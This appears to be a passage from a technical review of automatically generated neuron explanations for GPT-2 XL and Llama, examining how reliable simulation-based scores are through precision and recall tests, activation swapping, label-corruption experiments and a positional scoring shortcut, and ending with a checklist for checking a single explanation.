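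The largest reuse on ordinary neurons is by Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab. They explained all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more than OpenAI's total for GPT-2 XL. *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to Transluce's code, describes the lab's own scripts for finding top excerpts, writing explanations and scoring them. Choi and colleagues kept the neuron puzzles from OpenAI's release as worked examples for the explainer. Like OpenAI, they mixed top and random excerpts for scoring, but they used 20 top excerpts and only 5 random ones.

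Two changes reduced the cost of trying many explanations. GPT-4o mini, trained to write explanations like the best ones from an earlier round, wrote the new explanations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to predict activations directly, ran the simulations without OpenAI's long prompt. Writing explanations cost about $16,000 and simulation about $5,000, or $0.046 per neuron in total, for 25 attempts at each explanation.

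Each neuron also has two explanations, because Llama's neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. For example, one neuron has its most positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. OpenAI's code sets negative activations to 0 before giving them to the explainer, so its explanation would miss the Pacific Northwest places. Someone using the code on a model like Llama would need to run it twice to explain both, reversing the signs of the activations the second time.

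Choi and colleagues compared their automatic explanations with a human expert's on 100 neurons. The automatic explanations scored 0.61 and the expert's scored 0.55, although the expert could revise each explanation after seeing its score. The simulator had been trained on automatic explanations, which might have given them an advantage, but they also scored higher, 0.38 against 0.34, when the simulator was Llama-3.1-70B without that training. In 2023, OpenAI had used GPT-4 and found that human explanations scored higher than automatic ones.

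*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about images. These models convert images into tokens too, so a neuron has activations on parts of the picture as well as on words. The researchers used separate simulators for the image and the text, and gave each neuron a score for both.

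## Checking whether an explanation can be relied on

A high score means a model predicted a neuron's activations well on ten excerpts. The explanation may still fail on other text, and a better explanation might not have scored higher. Researchers have checked for both problems, with mostly discouraging results.

### Testing the best explanations on new sentences

In September 2023, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the explanation and on nothing else.

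The researchers first looked for text that fits an explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. For "days of the week", the sentences mention Wednesday, Thursday and so on. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest. The explanation's precision is the share of the remaining sentences on which the neuron activates. The researchers also looked for text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. They searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fit. The share that fit is the explanation's recall.

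Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. The usual way to combine the two is their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56

Explanations had an F1 of 0 when paired with random neurons, so the explanations do contain information about their own neurons. But even though these explanations are among the best in the dataset, their neurons stayed inactive on more than a third of the examples that should have activated them. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

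The test counted any activation above 0. This arguably makes recall an unfair measure, because OpenAI was mainly trying to explain strong activations, and a neuron's faint ones may follow no pattern. The low precision is harder to excuse, because even a faint activation would have counted as a success.

The neuron explained as "days of the week" also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tends not to activate on days that don't follow "on". It seems to respond to a grammatical pattern that often includes a day, so the explanation is only nearly right. Other neurons activate on the opposite of what their explanations describe. One explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responds about as strongly to major changes. Huang and colleagues found at least 6 such cases among 100 explanations with recall errors. More often, the neuron activated on an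 unrelated but coherent concept, as a polysemantic neuron would.

The published score did not help identify the better explanations among the 300. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, so there is little reason to prefer an explanation that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.85. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, so this result doesn't apply to larger differences, such as 0.9 versus 0.2.

### Why ten excerpts miss these errors

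Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. The five top excerpts will contain "2000", and the simulator will correctly predict high activations there. The error lowers the score only if "2001" happens to appear in the scoring excerpts, most likely in one of the five random ones. If a fraction *n* of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is

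1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in 0.1% of texts, the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score even if its precision is only 0.5 on a test that uses "2001" and the other year equally often. An even chance of seeing "2001" at least once would require about 693 random texts. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately writing sentences that contain "2001".

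EleutherAI makes the same criticism of simulation scoring, which it calls "biased toward recall". In its example, a simulator that marks the word "stop" in every context still gets a high correlation, even if the explanation is too broad.

Dropping the top excerpts doesn't help much. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of the score that uses only the five random excerpts. This version is less biased towards strong activations but noisier, and it would need a far larger sample to work for neurons that rarely activate.

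### Explanations that are too vague to test

Some explanations are hard to mark right or wrong because they are ambiguous. More than 30% of the explanations in the dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another common form is a general category followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It's unclear whether a neuron with this explanation should activate on a question mark.

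The dataset contains only the phrase, so if it is ambiguous, a user can't ask what was meant. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations people intend to act on. That would remove the ambiguity, though much of what neurons respond to would be difficult to write as a program. A user of the existing dataset can at least decide on one reading before looking at the activations, to avoid choosing whichever reading fits.

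### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

An explanation can accurately describe what activates a neuron even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether GPT-2 XL uses it, Huang and colleagues intervened on the model while it was running.

The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's activation on the 2000 prompt, then run the 2023 prompt with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

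They applied the test to six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL can do without errors, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Because one neuron was unlikely to have much effect, they swapped groups of neurons, from 1% to 100% of those under test. They chose each group at random, by GPT-4's explanations and scores, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the prompts.

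Groups chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random but far worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

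This is a demanding test. A neuron that outputs 5 for every year fits the explanation "years" perfectly, but swapping its value between two years changes nothing. Still, the groups chosen by activation did much better on the same test, although they had an advantage because they were chosen using activations on the test prompts.

The result is consistent with OpenAI's claims, since Bills and colleagues called the explanations "(imperfect)" and warned that they describe correlations, not effects. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the dataset to edit a model. According to Huang and colleagues, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would work about as well as choosing at random.

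### Testing the score with damaged labels

Huang and colleagues' results could mean that GPT-4 wrote poor explanations, or that the score failed to detect the poor ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring method along with 17 other ways of evaluating explanations.

An explanation can be treated as a set of labels, with a 1 for each input that fits it and a 0 for each that doesn't. If a neuron responds to pets, the correct labels are 1 for dogs and cats and 0 for other animals. The explanation "dogs" is too narrow because it labels cats 0, and "animals" is too broad because it labels every animal 1. A sound scoring method should score "pets" higher than either.

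To imitate these mistakes on a large scale, the researchers took correct labels and either deleted half of the 1s at random or added enough false 1s to double their number. To pass, a scoring method had to give noticeably lower scores after the change for more than 90% of neurons. The tests covered eight combinations of model and data, including GPT-2 XL's output units for the 500 most common tokens. Each output unit predicts a particular token, so its correct label is known.

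| Scoring method | Detected missing labels | Detected extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all inputs, average of eight settings | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs, average of eight settings | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs, GPT-2 XL | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs, GPT-2 XL | 74.7% | 50.7% |

Correlation is a good measure, but the choice of inputs causes problems. With top-and-random sampling, adding as many false labels as a GPT-2 XL unit already had lowered the score only about half the time.

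Oikarinen and colleagues trace the failure to rarity. They simulated an ideal neuron that matches its labels exactly, and sampled 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. None of the false labels fall on the top inputs, because those already have correct 1s. A false label can affect the score only by turning up among the random inputs. If the neuron is active on a fraction *f* of inputs, doubling the labels puts false ones on another fraction *f*, and the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − f)²⁵. This is Huang and colleagues' calculation with 25 random inputs instead of five texts, and it comes very close to the simulated results:

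| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Chance of sampling a false label | Simulated runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Correlation on all inputs doesn't have this weakness. For a rare concept with yes-or-no labels, it is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. If labels that were perfect now mark twice as many inputs as positive, recall stays at 1 and precision halves, so the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71 however rare the concept is.

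The exact failure rates probably don't apply to OpenAI's scores. Its five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, so they would include an error that affects one token in a thousand about 27% of the time, compared with 2.5%, if such errors were scattered evenly. The output units also differ from the feed-forward neurons in the dataset, although Oikarinen and colleagues got similar results for hidden units in image models.

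They suggest two remedies. The first is to keep oversampling the top inputs but correct the calculation so that each input counts in proportion to how common its kind is. This removes the bias on average, but it also requires many more random texts, because no correction can reveal an error that isn't in the sample. The second is to measure precision on sentences written for the test and recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did. This seems more practical for someone checking a few neurons.

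### Scoring well without the explanation

Chen found in October 2026 that a simple rule can beat GPT-4's published scores without using the explanations. The explanation files list the five top excerpts first, so the rule predicts 1 for every token in those and 0 for every token in the others. On 400 neurons, the rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and it scored higher on 287 of them.

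This works because a score goes up both for telling active excerpts from inactive ones and for telling active tokens from inactive ones within an excerpt. A small example with two excerpts of three tokens each shows these two abilities separately.

| | Excerpt 1 | Excerpt 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | |
| Prediction with the right excerpt only | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 |
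| Prediction with the right position only | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.63 |

The prediction of 1, 1, 1 contains no information about which token matters, but it still scores 0.45. Chen splits the score *r* into a part for each ability:

r = r_within × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_between × η × η̂

Here r_within is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's own average, and r_between is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a prediction is constant within each excerpt, the within-excerpt term is zero and the prediction can score at most η. In the small example, η is 0.45. For the 400 neurons it averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160.

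GPT-4 didn't use this rule because, as Chen points out, its simulator was never given the order of the excerpts, which the rule relies on. Knowing the order also couldn't have produced GPT-4's correlation of 0.143 within excerpts. The comparison shows that a score of around 0.2 doesn't prove that an explanation identifies the right tokens, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's simulations are worthless. Chen also thought of the rule after seeing the data, which tends to make a rule look better than it is, though this one is so simple that the effect is probably small.

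By the same split, 0.027 of the commercial model Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 came from distinguishing between excerpts, and the other 0.010 came from distinguishing between tokens. When Chen compared the rank order of the activations instead of their sizes, Jev no longer led, averaging 0.074 to GPT-4's 0.083.

The best evidence for the explanations is that shuffling them among the neurons cut Jev's average score from 0.197 to 0.017, so GPT-4's phrases must contain information about their neurons. But for 66 of the 400 neurons, Jev scored higher with another neuron's explanation than with the right one.

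Some of Neuronpedia's scores for SAE features can have a similar flaw. They come from a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In a sample of 500 GPT-2 Small features, 91% of the active texts had their highest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and found no sign that the models had used this shortcut. In a separate test on 49 features, Jev's scores were lower on texts without the position cue, but the features stayed in a similar order. The scores may therefore be more reliable for comparing features than as absolute measures.

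### A checklist for one explanation

- Decide what the explanation covers before looking at the activations. Settle what "related to" or "specifically" includes, and how high an activation has to be to count.
- Write about 20 sentences that fit the explanation, run GPT-2 XL on them and count how many activate the neuron. Vary the surrounding grammar.
- Add near misses, such as opposites, neighbouring examples ("2001" for "2000") and unrelated words in the same grammatical position.
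- Go through the quantile samples in the activation file and count how many of the active tokens fit the explanation.
- Compare the published score with the score for predicting 1 on the first five excerpts and 0 on the rest. Calculate the correlation within excerpts too. Both need only the explanation file.
- When running a simulator, repeat the run with shuffled explanations.
- Before claiming that a neuron affects the model's output, change its activation and measure what happens. To choose neurons for editing, start from their activations, not their explanations.
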